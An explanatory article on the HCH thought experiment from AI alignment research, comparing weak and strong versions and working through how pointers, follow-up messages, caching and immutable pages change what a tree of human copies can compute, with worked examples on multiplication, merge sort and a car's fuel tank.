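# Weak and strong HCH: what message passing and pointers add to a tree of humans

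## HCH and its two versions

HCH is a thought experiment from research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that refers to itself because the process is recursive. A person receives a question and may ask copies of themselves smaller questions. Each copy may do the same, and each uses the answers it receives to answer its own question. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH to make precise the vague idea of the conclusion a particular human would reach with far more time and help than anyone has. In weak HCH, the copies exchange only written questions and answers. In strong HCH, their messages can also contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for stored material or earlier conversations.

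*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post that Christiano first put online in January 2016, defines HCH through a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Adam Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, quotes an older formulation, under another name, in which Christiano spends a few days on a question with all the ordinary tools plus an oracle that instantly returns his "considered judgment" on any other question. Shimi points out that nobody can test HCH against real considered judgments, because the process that would produce them does not exist. He treats HCH as an ideal to aim at, though an unusually detailed one, since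 it comes with a procedure.

Readers of Christiano's post asked whether the procedure ever finishes. Richard Kennaway objected that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's policy. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, theAI does simulate an endless series of copies that do no work, but if he answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions, the tree ends. He can avoid loops by including in each subquestion how far the splitting has gone, or the whole chain of questions above it. Christiano conceded a related point to another commenter, cousin_it: if the chain of questions never ends, the definition allows a class of solutions rather than a single HCH, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones, if there are any.

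HCH is therefore a family of trees, and Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post, named two of its settings, the choice of human and the time each copy gets to think. The time limit answers Kennaway's further worry that Hugh would only get his own unaided answer sooner, because many copies with a day each can do work that one person cannot do in a day. Cousin_it asked what a tree could manage if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels in all. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to somewhere near general relativity, "at least if we strengthen the model by allowing pointers", and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was not persuaded, because one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. The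 objection has force because no copy works for more than a day. Anything the tree learns must be passed on in the messages between copies, so their format matters a great deal.

### The limit of a training method

Nobody can run HCH, and researchers care about it mainly because of a training method called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begin with tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Their method gives a human H several copies of the current model, X. H breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, H combines the answers, and X learns to predict the combined answer. At first X answers at random and H does everything. Then X learns the simple answers, H uses them to build slightly harder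 ones, and X learns those too. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes the team as Amp(M), a human with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) pushes the two towards the point where they agree, which is HCH. If HCH would give bad answers, then a model trained this way would give them too, even if the training succeeded perfectly.

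Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains where the tree comes from by following the training round by round. After one round, a woman called Hannah can consult a fast, slightly worse imitation of herself. The next model imitates Hannah working with that helper. When she consults the new model, she is in effect consulting copies of herself who each consult further copies, and every round adds a level to the tree.

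The match is exact only in the limit, which Hubinger describes as infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real model has to reach the tree's answers with less computation, which is sometimes impossible. In Harth's example, an HCH tree could play chess perfectly by exploring every possible game, but a trained model could not. Christiano also defined versions of HCH that someone could build. In one, the machine's answer is what a prediction algorithm P predicts the human would say after consulting that same machine. This generally predicts HCH less well than asking P to predict HCH directly, but it is easier to implement. Christiano's hunch was that such a system would probably not have the full abilities of P.

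It is also unclear whether the ideal would be any good. It relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that any hard question can be broken down into easier ones whose answers settle it. Hubinger notes that if some problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, then training towards HCH will not solve them. The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the techniques that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still described which tasks can be usefully split up as an open question.

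### Weak HCH, worked through

Christiano's original definition describes weak HCH. Each copy of the human is a node in the tree. A node receives a question in text, may ask subquestions in text, reads the answers and sends a reply, after which it no longer exists.

In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the research organisation Ought works through the question "What is 351 × 5019?". One person with a pencil could answer it, so the reader can concentrate on who sees what. The steps below split the product a little more finely than Ought does.

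The top node starts with a page that holds the question, an empty space for subquestions and an empty space for the reply. It notices that 351 is 300 + 50 + 1 and writes its first subquestion, "What is 300 × 5019?". A new node starts with only that sentence on its page. It could multiply directly, but suppose it asks a node of its own for 3 × 5019, reads 15,057, adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700. That number appears on the top node's page under the subquestion. The top node then asks for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 in turn, reads 250,950 and 5,019, adds the three numbers and replies 1,761,669.

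| Node | Question on its page | Subquestions it asks, with the answers it reads | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019: 1,505,700; 50 × 5019: 250,950; 1 × 5019: 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| Child | What is 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019: 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| Child | What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| Child | What is 1 × 5019? | none | 5,019 |
| Grandchild | What is 3 × 5019? | none | 15,057 |

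Each row of the table shows everything that one node ever sees. The node with 50 × 5019 does not know that anybody wants 351 × 5019, or that another copy has worked on 300 × 5019. The top node does not know that a grandchild existed. It has three numbers and must decide whether to believe them. It could run a rough check, say by asking a fresh node for 300 × 5000 and seeing whether 1,505,700 is close to the result, but that would only give it another answer and would not show how the child got its number.

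In Ought's example, each worker gets fifteen minutes. In the ideal version, a node's clock stops while it waits for answers to its subquestions, so the answers seem to arrive at once. Otherwise the entire tree would have to fit into the top node's fifteen minutes. With real workers, Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a different person take over the page when the answer comes in. That person knows only what is on the page, so any thoughts the first worker did not write down are lost, and a node is closer to a page of notes than to a particular person. Real trees also have to end somewhere, so Ought gives each page a budget of calls to human workers, and the worker decides how many of those calls each subquestion may use.

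### Where plain text runs out

The number 5019 appears in all five questions in the table because a node must write out anything it passes to another node, which must then read it. This is easy with four digits, but Ought gives sorting a list of a million elements as an example of a task that fails under this rule. The first node's fifteen minutes would run out long before it finished reading the list, so it could not start dividing the list among other nodes. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger formalizes this restriction. He lets questions and answers be any finite strings of natural language, and he models the human as able to do an amount of work that grows no faster than a polynomial (roughly, a fixed power) in the length of the question. Under those assumptions, the same polynomial limits the length of the reply, because the human has to produce it.

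Christiano and colleagues had already avoided this limit in their 2018 training setup. They attached a large amount of material to a small question, such as a hundred-page design document to a question about its biggest risks, and let the human look at small parts of the document as needed. They hoped H could split the question into pieces that each depend on less and less of the document. Their practical method therefore differs from a tree in which every node reads everything it receives.

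The text-only tree is also awkward when an answer is unclear. Suppose a node asks for the size of a football field and gets the answer "4351 square meters". If the node meant soccer, it may suspect that the answer is about American football, but it cannot check with the node that replied, which no longer exists. It can ask a new copy a better question, but that copy has seen none of the earlier work, so the question must include anything it needs from that work. Because all the copies are the same person, a node can often guess what another meant by a phrase, but not what the other learned from its own subquestions.

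The tree can also repeat work, as Vaniver described in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture and sees that he could do it with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy working on lemma A finds that it needs three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks for those. The copy working on Aa sees a proof and sends it back. Information moves only up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts and when it finishes. So if Aa is useful in many other places, copies in separate branches may prove it thousands of times.

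A node that foresaw the need for Aa could prove it first and copy the result into every subquestion, but a lemma's usefulness often becomes clear only several levels further down. Repeating the proof doesn't change the answer in the ideal tree, which has unlimited labour. If the tree has a budget, each repetition uses calls that could have gone to something new.

### What "strong" adds

Christiano extended the definition in a second post called "Strong HCH", and later writers have taken rather different things from it.

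Ought credits it with "internal dialog." In the weak tree, asking a question also creates the node that answers it. Ought separates these steps. A node first gets a pointer to a copy that has not seen anything yet, then sends it a question. The node receives an answer and a new pointer, which refers to the copy as it is after the exchange. The node can then send a second message to the new pointer, asking about the soccer field, and the copy can see the first exchange. Messages can also contain these pointers, so a node can tell one copy to have two others debate a question and report their arguments. Ought's taxonomy also includes pointers to data, which let a node pass on a number or a book without looking at its contents, but it traces those to a separate idea, annotated functional programming, and introduces them before dialog.

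Hubinger's strong HCH is much simpler. It differs from his weak version only in that questions and answers may contain pointers to any amount of text, which may itself contain pointers. Each node needs to answer only once. This is enough for his purpose, which is to work out how hard a problem each kind of tree can solve. According to the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, adding text pointers alone expands what the tree can solve from problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time to every problem that an algorithm can decide.

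Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which covers Christiano's proposals, describes weak HCH as an infinite tree of humans in boxes. In strong HCH, the humans can communicate with each other directly and can read from and write to a shared external memory.

| Source | Pointers to stored text | Consulting a node again | Shared memory that nodes can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* | Yes | No | No |
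| Ought | Yes, from a separate proposal | Yes, and messages can contain pointers to nodes | No |
| Zhu, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* | Not mentioned | Nodes communicate directly | Yes |

In Hubinger's tree, a node still receives messages only from its parent and its own children, as in the multiplication example, but the messages can hold more. In Zhu's, by contrast, a person in one branch can write something that a person in a distant branch later reads, without any node above them having passed it on. Ought avoids this because it wants a one-line job description for the human, "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", and that line stops being clear guidance once an action can change distant computations without going through the parent. For that reason, when a node in Ought's scheme receives a new message, a new version of the node is added next to the old one,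 which remains available, so nothing already in the tree changes.

The claim that strong HCH is more powerful, or harder to check, is therefore unclear unless we know which additions the writer meant. The most useful working definition, which is close to Ought's, is that messages may contain pointers and nodes can receive further messages after they reply. Under this definition, shared memory that anyone can overwrite is a separate addition with its own problems.

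### Whose HCH?

The meaning of the unqualified name has also varied. When Christiano coined "HCH", it meant the simple tree of questions and answers, which Shimi notes that people "nowadays" call weak HCH. Hubinger's 2020 overview still uses the bare name for a tree of humans who consult each other, with no mention of pointers. Zhu writes in his FAQ that most people take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano himself had come to mean the strong one whenever he used the term. The FAQ is good evidence about Christiano's usage, because he read it, had serious errors in earlier drafts corrected, and endorsed the result as a reasonable representation of his views. Still, in his exchange about calculus and general relativity, Christiano said pointers would "strengthen the model", so the HCH under discussion there evidently did not have them yet. Shimi uses the name for either version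 because the questions he asks about HCH are the same for both, though he grants that the answers can differ.

Even people who know the proposals well have confused the two versions. In a forum thread about how the schemes relate, one respondent described weak HCH as a single line of delegation, in which each person hands the problem to one other, and took branching to be a feature of strong HCH. This puzzled the questioner, because a chain like that could compute a factorial, where each step needs only the previous result, but seemed a poor fit for a question such as whether to get laser eye surgery, which splits into several parts. The questioner also pointed out that Zhu's FAQ shows even the weak version as a tree. The respondent withdrew the claim after rereading the FAQ and Christiano's "Strong HCH" post. Both versions are trees, and the multiplication above, with its three subquestions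 under one node, needs only weak HCH.

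## Passing material on without reading it

The nodes in the multiplication example could read everything they received, because each number had only a few digits. For longer material, strong HCH has data pointers, which are labels that stand for stored text. A node that receives a pointer can open it, pass it on unread, or include it in a new message.

Ought explains the mechanism with the same multiplication. This time the top node writes "What is 300 × 5019?" with square brackets around each number. The brackets make each number a separate message inside the question, so the next node sees only "What is #1 × #2?" If it asks to view #2, it sees 5019. It can also leave both messages closed and ask a node of its own, "Is #1 equal to 1?" If the answer is yes, it can reply with #2, completing the multiplication without seeing either number.

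A message behind a label can itself contain labels, so one label can stand for a whole library. Opening a label shows a short text and a few more labels, and a node spends time only on the parts it opens.

### Sorting a list too long to read

In Ought's sorting example, a weak tree fails at the first node because the human there has only fifteen minutes to read a list of a million numbers. At one number per second, reading it would take more than eleven days. This failure depends on every node having the same fixed time. In Hubinger's formal model, a node's working time grows with the length of its question, so a weak tree could sort the list.

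With pointers, the tree can use merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945. Merge sort cuts a list of numbers in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front numbers and taking the smaller one. The cutting stops when every piece is a single number.

Suppose the list is 41, 7, 88, 23, 56, 12, 95 and 34. Whoever asks the question has to store it in a form that lets a node split it without reading the numbers. One way is to store the list as two labels, one for each half, and to store each half the same way, down to single numbers. A sorted list can instead be stored as one label for its smallest number and another for the rest. The table shows what three of the nodes see. Label numbering restarts on each page, so #1 means something different to each node.

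| Node | Question on its page | What it opens | What it asks, with the label it gets back | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sort the list #1. | #1: "the numbers in #2, then the numbers in #3" | Sort the list #2: #4. Sort the list #3: #5. Merge the sorted lists #4 and #5: #6 | #6 |
| Merging node | Merge the sorted lists #1 and #2. | #1: "#3, then the list #4"; #2: "#5, then the list #6"; #3: 7; #5: 12 | Merge the sorted lists #4 and #2: #7 | #3, then the list #7 |
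| Child of the merging node | Merge the sorted lists #1 and #2. | #1: "#3, then the list #4"; #2: "#5, then the list #6"; #3: 23; #5: 12 | Merge the sorted lists #1 and #6: #7 | #5, then the list #7 |

The top node gets the whole list sorted without seeing any of the numbers. When it asks for the merge, other nodes have already sorted the halves into 7, 23, 41, 88 and 12, 34, 56, 95. The merging node looks at the two front numbers, takes the 7 and leaves the rest to its child. The child sees 23 and 12 and takes the 12. After seven comparisons one of the lists is empty, and the last node in the chain returns what remains of the other, 95.

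Merging two lists with *m* items in total takes at most *m* − 1 comparisons, since the last item has nothing left to be compared with. For eight numbers, the four merges of single numbers need one comparison each, the two merges of pairs need up to three each, and the final merge needs up to seven. The total is at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, and this list needs all 17. In general, *n* numbers need at most *nk* − 2*ᵏ* + 1 comparisons, where *k* is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to at least *n*. For a million numbers, *k* is 20 and the limit is 20,000,000 − 1,048,576 + 1 = 18,951,425, or about 19 million.

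The pages do not get any longer, since a merging node in the million-number tree still sees only two numbers and a few labels. But the tree gets very large. It may need about 22 million nodes, including those that cut lists and those that find a list empty. At a minute each, their work would add up to 42 years without a break. This is an absurd way to sort numbers, but it lets the tree sort a list that none of its members could have read.

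The tree is also very deep, because every merging node hands the remaining work to a child. The final merge of a million numbers can run through a chain of a million nodes. The ideal tree has no depth limit, but a real one would. Pointers allow a shallower tree, in which a node asks ten children in turn to do a tenth of the steps each. The node gives each child a label for the current state of the merge and gets back a label for the new state. The state consists of what remains of both lists and what is already in order. If the children divide their share in the same way, a million steps fit into seven levels, and only the nodes at the bottom level need to open the state.

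### A book behind one label

Ought's other example is a request to summarize a book that begins like Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The node's page reads "Summarize the book #1". When the node opens #1, it sees the opening line and a label, #2, for the rest. Behind #2 are the next sentence and a label #3, and so on. Programmers call this structure a linked list, and it works equally well with a full page of the book in each message. Ought points out that clicking an arrow to turn a page on a screen uses the same device, even though no label is visible.

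Ought shows only the first few openings. To finish, the node could read a page, ask a child to summarize the rest of the book, which is behind the next label, and combine the child's summary with its own notes. A 300-page book would then need 300 nodes. The node that reads page 300 would not know who the characters are, so each node should also pass on notes about the story so far. Those notes can go behind a label too, in case they grow long.

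The way someone stores the book affects how easily a node can reach a given page. In a linked list, a node has to open the first 199 pages to reach page 200. If the first message is a table of contents with a label for every chapter, a node with a question about the ending can go straight to the last chapter.

Summarizing is also harder than sorting in a way that labels do not fix. A merging node needs only two numbers to do its step correctly, whatever the others are. But a remark on page 12 of a novel may matter only because of something that happens on page 250, and the node reading page 12 cannot know that. Any node with the right labels can open both pages, but somebody in the tree has to think of comparing them.

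### Sharing results

Pointers help with the problem Vaniver described, in which many branches separately prove the same lemma. Once a node has a proof of the lemma, it can include the proof's label, which is only a few characters long, in every later subquestion. Children that don't need the proof never open it. A node deep in the tree can also attach labels for useful lemmas to its reply, and the nodes above can pass them on.

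A node can still use only the labels that someone has given it, and it has no index for looking up what a distant branch has proved. If two branches work at the same time, neither can use the other's lemmas until both have replied to a node above them, which is too late. The node above could instead run them one after the other and pass a growing collection of lemmas from each to the next. This avoids repetition but takes longer, and every node then has to spend part of its time searching the collection for useful lemmas.

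Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program in which a user plays the nodes of a tree, implements much of this. The answer to each subquestion is hidden behind a label until the user types a command to open it. The program stores each text only once, so if a user enters a text that is already stored, the new label points to the existing copy. Two branches that prove a lemma in exactly the same words would therefore share one stored proof, but each would still have had to work out the proof itself.

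Patchwork also lets nodes pass on answers that do not exist yet. A node can ask three questions in a row before anyone has answered any of them, putting the label for the first answer into the second question and the label for the second answer into the third. It has to wait only when it opens a label. Ought's taxonomy suggests going further and putting off each subtask until someone needs its result. If a node wanted only the smallest of the million numbers, each merge would then have to make just its first comparison, and the tree would need 999,999 comparisons instead of up to 19 million.

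The disadvantage is that a node can build on an answer that never comes. In Ought's example, a node asks for seven times a number that it refers to by a label, but the label stands for a message that another node couldn't answer the question. Ought suggests preparing two continuations, one for success and one for failure. The program would follow the more likely one and go back if it turned out to be wrong.

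### Reusing replies

Caching can prevent repeated work even where nobody has passed on a label. The system saves every reply together with the page that the person saw. Before showing anyone a page, it checks for a saved reply to an identical page and uses that reply if there is one. After one copy of Hugh has answered "Prove lemma Aa", the system reuses his answer whenever the same question comes up in another branch.

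This works only if a person would always respond to the same page the same way, which Patchwork assumes. The assumption is reasonable for exact copies of one human but doubtful for a group of paid workers. The pages must also match exactly, so a node that words the lemma differently gets no benefit. Ought suggests machine learning could help the system recognize questions that mean the same thing.

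Pointers make caching far more powerful. If a person chose a reply without opening a label, the text behind the label cannot have influenced the choice, so the system can reuse the reply whatever that text is.

Ought illustrates this with the question "What is the length of list #1?" The node first asks whether #1 is empty. If the answer is yes, it replies 0. If the answer is no, it asks for the remainder of the list after the first item and receives a label, #2. It then asks for the length of #2, receives #3, asks for 1 + #3, receives #4, and replies #4. The child that finds the remainder's length sees the same question its parent saw, with a different list behind the label. The person's six choices therefore cover this part of the work for every possible list. The system still needs replies to the smaller questions, such as whether a list is empty, but it can save those too.

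The system can reuse a node's reply more often when the node opens less of its material. The merging nodes in the sorting example made poor use of caching because they opened their labels. One of them saw 7 and 12, so its reply can be reused only when those two numbers come up again. It could have asked "Is #3 smaller than #5?" and read only a yes or a no. Its page would then contain no numbers, and a handful of saved choices would cover all 19 million comparisons. Some node has to look at the numbers eventually, but it can look at one digit of each at a time, and there are only a hundred possible pairs of digits.

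This makes the person's job more like a programmer's, because each choice becomes a rule for cases the person has never seen, and a mistake in the rule affects all of them. The person also can't notice when a particular list is strange, such as when one of its entries is a word.

Budgets make caching less effective. If each page shows how many calls to human workers remain, a page with 900 calls left differs from an otherwise identical page with 899, and the system has to ask a person again. In the list-length example, every child has a smaller budget than its parent, so almost no saved replies would match. Patchwork has no budgets, but its accompanying notes include proposals to round the budget to the nearest power of ten, or to hide it behind a label so that a node can ask about it when necessary. Without a budget, saved replies can trigger one another forever, so the program needs a special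 check to prevent that.

Caching only saves human effort, so Ought treats it as a practical matter, separate from its main question of what a tree can do in principle.

### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano assumed pointers when he guessed that a tree with ten levels and one day per person might start without calculus and reach roughly general relativity. Nine-tenths of the 1.1 billion people in that tree are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask.

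Because a node's clock stops while it waits, it can ask its ten questions one at a time and include the results so far in the next question. If every node does this, the tree resembles a line of a billion people, each of whom continues from the notes of those before. Without pointers, each person would have to read all the notes in a day and still have time to add something. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, about one long book, so the notes would have to be shorter than that. With pointers, the notes can fill a library, and each person can open just the pages that matter for one small step.

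Pointers partly answer cousin_it's objection that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. Much of using calculus is applying written rules, which doesn't take fluency. Suppose a node receives the question "What is the derivative of #1?", opens the label and finds "#2 times #3". The rule for products is in the notes. The node asks for the derivatives of #2 and #3, gets back #4 and #5, and replies "#4 times #3, plus #2 times #5". This takes a few minutes, and the node doesn't need to know what #2 and #3 are. A tree of beginners could differentiate a formula too long for any of them to read.

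Pointers help much less with discovery. The tree starts without calculus, so somebody in it has to see that rates of change deserve a definition, and then somebody has to invent the product rule. General relativity requires a connection between gravity and the geometry of space and time, and people usually make connections like that after years with a subject. Even if a node can access everything the tree has ever written, it needs some understanding to know which labels to open, and it has one day to acquire that understanding.

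With a billion days available, the tree could try to make up for this by proposing huge numbers of ideas and testing each one. It would then need people who can recognize a good theory of gravity within a day. This may be easier than inventing the theory, because a test can often be split into calculations like the derivative above. Whether all of the testing can be split up is the question of factored cognition, which remains open even with pointers.

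Christiano offered the estimate tentatively, saying that it depends on the human and is hard to know. cousin_it asked him to explain the thinking behind it, perhaps by describing typical days for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not reply in that thread.

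## Follow-up questions and stored state

Data pointers let a node read anything that other nodes have written, but not ask the people who wrote it follow-up questions. Agent pointers make this possible because they refer to nodes instead of texts.

### Asking the same node again

In Ought's notation, agent pointers begin with @. A parent creates a node and receives @1, a pointer to a copy of the human that has not read anything. When the parent sends @1 a question, the reply comes with @2, a pointer to the same copy with that exchange in memory. @1 is unchanged, so the parent can still ask it something else.

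Suppose the parent is planning a long drive in an old car. It has the owner's manual behind a label, #1, and needs to know how many litres of fuel the tank holds. The child opens the manual, finds the specifications and replies "12 gallons". The parent can't convert this to litres yet, because 12 US gallons are 45.4 litres and 12 imperial gallons are 54.6. It sends a follow-up message to the same child, @2, which remembers seeing the address of an English printer inside the cover and replies that the gallons are imperial.

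| Sent to | Message | Reply | New pointer | What the new copy remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @1 | How much fuel does the car in manual #1 hold? | 12 gallons | @2 | The first exchange and the pages it opened |
| @2 | US or imperial gallons? | Imperial | @3 | All that @2 remembers, and the question about gallons |
| @2 | What tyre pressure does the manual recommend? | 26 pounds per square inch | @4 | All that @2 remembers, and the question about tyres |

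The third message goes to the earlier copy, so the conversation now has two continuations. The copy at @3 was asked about gallons and the copy at @4 about tyres, and neither has seen the other's question. The parent can return to any of the four pointers repeatedly. This helps when the wording of a question might sway the answer. If the parent had written "Surely those are US gallons?" and the copy had agreed too readily, the parent could go back to @2 and ask again in neutral words.

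Creating a node takes no work, because every node starts as the same human with an empty page. Ought notes that the command for creating one only returns a label for that starting point. Weak HCH is the special case in which every message goes to that starting point, labeled @1.

With follow-up messages, a node's page can no longer be just one question at the top and one reply at the bottom, so Ought lists in order everything the node has read and done. A child can reply with a question of its own, such as "Do you want litres or gallons?", and continue when the parent answers. In a talk on factored cognition, Ought (2018) mentions such clarifying questions as an optional addition to its basic design.

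### Starting over in the weak tree

In weak HCH, the parent would have to ask a new node the question about gallons and copy out the manual for it, or at least the parts that could answer the question. The parent may not know which parts those are. If the needed information came from one of the child's own subquestions, the parent has never seen it and cannot pass it on.

A careful parent would have asked at the start for the capacity in litres and the evidence for it. But a parent can't foresee every ambiguity, and it has to repeat the conversation so far in each follow-up question. If every exchange takes 100 words, the second question repeats 100 words, the third 200 and the tenth 900, which adds 4,500 words of repetition to a 1,000-word conversation.

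Data pointers remove most of that burden even without agent pointers. The child can store a record of its work and include the record's label in its reply, and the parent can ask a fresh node, "A copy of you did the work in #2. Which gallons did it mean?" Ought's Patchwork program has no follow-up messages but comes close to this, since each answer arrives with a second label for the page on which the child worked it out. That record does not show which labels the child opened, so a fresh node reading it would not know that the child had looked inside the cover. An agent pointer also preserves whatever the child noticed but didn't write down.

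### Putting two nodes in touch

Messages can contain agent pointers, so a parent can put one child in contact with another. Suppose it asks a second child to plan the fuel stops and adds, "For questions about the car, ask @3," where @3 points to the first child. The second child can now ask the first how far the car goes on a full tank. It receives an answer and a new pointer to a version of the first child that remembers the question.

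The parent decides whether to introduce the two children, but it learns only what they report of their exchange. Its own @3 does not change. If the second child mentions that the car will be towing a caravan, only the new version of the first child knows about the caravan. The parent can reach that version only if the second child includes the new pointer in its reply.

Christiano gives another use for this, in which a message asks for the smallest item in a list "according to" a particular agent, who acts as the rule for comparing items. For instance, a node could learn what a customer likes in a car, and the parent could then ask the tree to sort a million cars in the order this node prefers. All 19 million comparisons could go to the same version of the node, even at the same moment, without influencing one another.

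But this also means the node can't notice when its judgments conflict. It might prefer car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. You can't see the cycle from any single comparison, and the order of the final list depends on which pairs the merging nodes asked about. Another node would have to collect the judgments and look for contradictions.

### Why nothing gets overwritten

An agent pointer could instead have stood for one lasting node whose memory changes with every message. Or the whole tree could have shared a memory that any node can overwrite, as in Zhu's description of strong HCH. Zhu thought a shared memory would let the tree accumulate knowledge, and that the people in it would act somewhat like ants in a colony, though he said he was still confused about the details.

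Christiano argued against overwriting stored material when he described meta-execution, a scheme that builds on strong HCH. Many ways of organizing a computation are equally powerful, but here a person carries out every step and has to know what to do. If nothing ever changes, that person only has to work out a good reply to a message, and people already have a rough idea of what makes a reply accurate and helpful. Once stored material can change, the person must also decide when they should change it, which depends on how every other node uses it. Ordinary programs settle this with conventions that differ from program to program. A tree for every kind of task would need conventions that suit all tasks, and the human would have to know them from the start.

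Suppose the tree keeps a shared note, "Tank: 12", and a node that works in litres changes it to 54.6. A node in another branch still reads the note as gallons. Both nodes act sensibly on what they can see, but the second now plans a route as if the car could go more than four times its real range.

Ought's rule is that a node affects the rest of the tree only through its parent. Under this rule, the node that works in litres would write a second note and return it to its parent. The parent knows why it wanted the number and can decide who should get the new version. The node can then follow Ought's instruction to return what is most helpful to its parent, without thinking about anyone else.

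The drawback is that information moves slowly between branches. In the ten-level tree that Christiano and cousin_it discussed, a discovery on the bottom level may need nine replies to reach the top and then nine questions to reach the bottom of another branch. Any node along the way might fail to pass it on.

An immutable tree can still have a memory if a parent passes a growing collection of lemmas from one child to the next. Old versions of the collection stay available, and people can use a new version only if someone passes it to them. But if two children revise the same version at the same time, their parent has to merge the results.

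Christiano's case rests on simplicity. He wrote that he knew of no comparably simple approach in any other model of computation, and asked to hear from anyone who did. One compromise would be a shared noticeboard where nodes can add entries but not alter old ones. This would prevent the worst accidents, such as the mistake with the fuel tank, and let distant branches share their lemmas. But each node would have to judge what nodes elsewhere in the tree might need, as well as what its parent needs. Its reply could also depend on whether it read the board before or after another node posted. Its job would therefore still be harder to describe than the one Ought sets out in a single sentence.

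### Pages that change

Ought nevertheless considers letting workers change some things. The mildest case is a page with named slots. On an ordinary page, each new result appears below the last. With slots, a worker can ask a question and choose which slot the answer goes in, replacing whatever was there.

This keeps pages short, but it makes a series of workers less like a single person. Someone who had handled the page from the beginning would remember what an edit removed, while the next worker sees only the current version. Ought suggests that this may not matter, and that instead of having one person take several actions in fifteen minutes, the scheme could give each worker the full fifteen minutes to make one change. Letting workers edit the page as free text would be more complicated, because the scheme would also need a rule for where the answers to subquestions go.

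A system can also allow editing while keeping stored pages immutable. In Ought's Patchwork, one command replaces everything on a worker's scratchpad by making a new version of the page that links to the previous one.

Patchwork does not let anyone change a question already in the tree. If much work has been done below a question before a worker realizes it was badly worded, they can ask a new one and attach labels for the old question and its computation, so that the new nodes can reuse what is still good. Ought thought this would need some work before it was as convenient as editing, and was prepared to reconsider real edits if such workarounds were not good enough.

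In the schemes so far, a node cannot correct its reply after sending it. A mistake by the top node makes the final answer wrong, and a mistake further down can too if nobody notices. Ought therefore considers a bigger change, persistent pages, which stay open after a reply. Each page starts with an empty answer, and the system shows it to one worker after another, who each make a small improvement or pass. When somebody changes a reply, the system marks the parent's page as stale, meaning another worker needs to look at it, and it does the same to the child's page when somebody rewords a subquestion.

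If a child's reply changes from "12 gallons" to "54.6 litres", someone must recalculate the car's range on the parent's page. That may change the parent's own reply, which makes the page above it out of date, and so on up the tree. Changes still pass only between parents and children, so the one-sentence instruction still applies, but a node can no longer assume that a reply it has read will stay the same.

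It also becomes unclear who should work on what. Before, only one page needed an action at any moment. Now workers could improve any page, and they can't choose among the pages because each worker sees only one. Ought thinks that cycling through all the pages may be good enough in theory, though a poor order could waste a lot of labour. It had a simpler form of this problem with Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions. Ought (2018) had expected human managers to assign the pages, but this proved harder than it thought, so it wrote an automatic scheduler that handles subquestions before the questions above them. In the long run, it wanted the tree itself to decide, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

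Dealing with subquestions first does not fully work for persistent pages, because changes also travel down from parent to child. A parent can reword a question, the child can change its reply, and the new reply can prompt the parent to reword again. A budget would eventually end this loop. Ought's best guess is that each page should start with a small share of its parent's budget, receive more if it seems worthwhile, and return what it doesn't need. Returning budget takes some discipline, and participants in the Mosaic trials had not settled whether to use all their time or give some back.

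More work also means more chances for error. If one action in a hundred is a mistake, a tree with a hundred actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. Ought hoped that repeated improvement would help catch such mistakes, but did not work out how. A later worker can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so extra rounds help only if workers correct more errors than they add.

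### A world that does not wait

Agent pointers work only if the earlier version of a node still exists. The car's owner has no earlier version, so once the tree has asked the owner a question, it can't return to the moment before. Ought thinks this hardly matters for looking things up on Wikipedia, which changes slowly compared with the time a tree needs. It does matter in a conversation with a user, where every message changes the situation and nodes that all wrote to the user directly would interfere with each other.

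One answer is a pointer that works only once. The tree begins with &1, which no node can copy. If a parent passes &1 to a child, the parent loses it. Sending a message uses up &1, and the user's reply includes &2, which can be used to send the next message. Therefore, only one node can talk to the user at a time, and the conversation has a single order.

This loses most of the benefits of agent pointers. A parent can't try two wordings of the same question or let two branches ask questions at once. It also has to trust the child to return the latest pointer, because without it the tree can no longer reach the user.

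Ought's alternative keeps everything immutable. After each message from the user, the system adds the message to a record of the conversation and reruns the entire tree, with a label for the longer record in the opening question. Nodes that open the record may then act differently. Twenty messages would require twenty runs, but most pages may not depend on the latest message. If the pages persist, the system can mark only the affected ones as stale and reuse the rest.

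### When the nodes are real people

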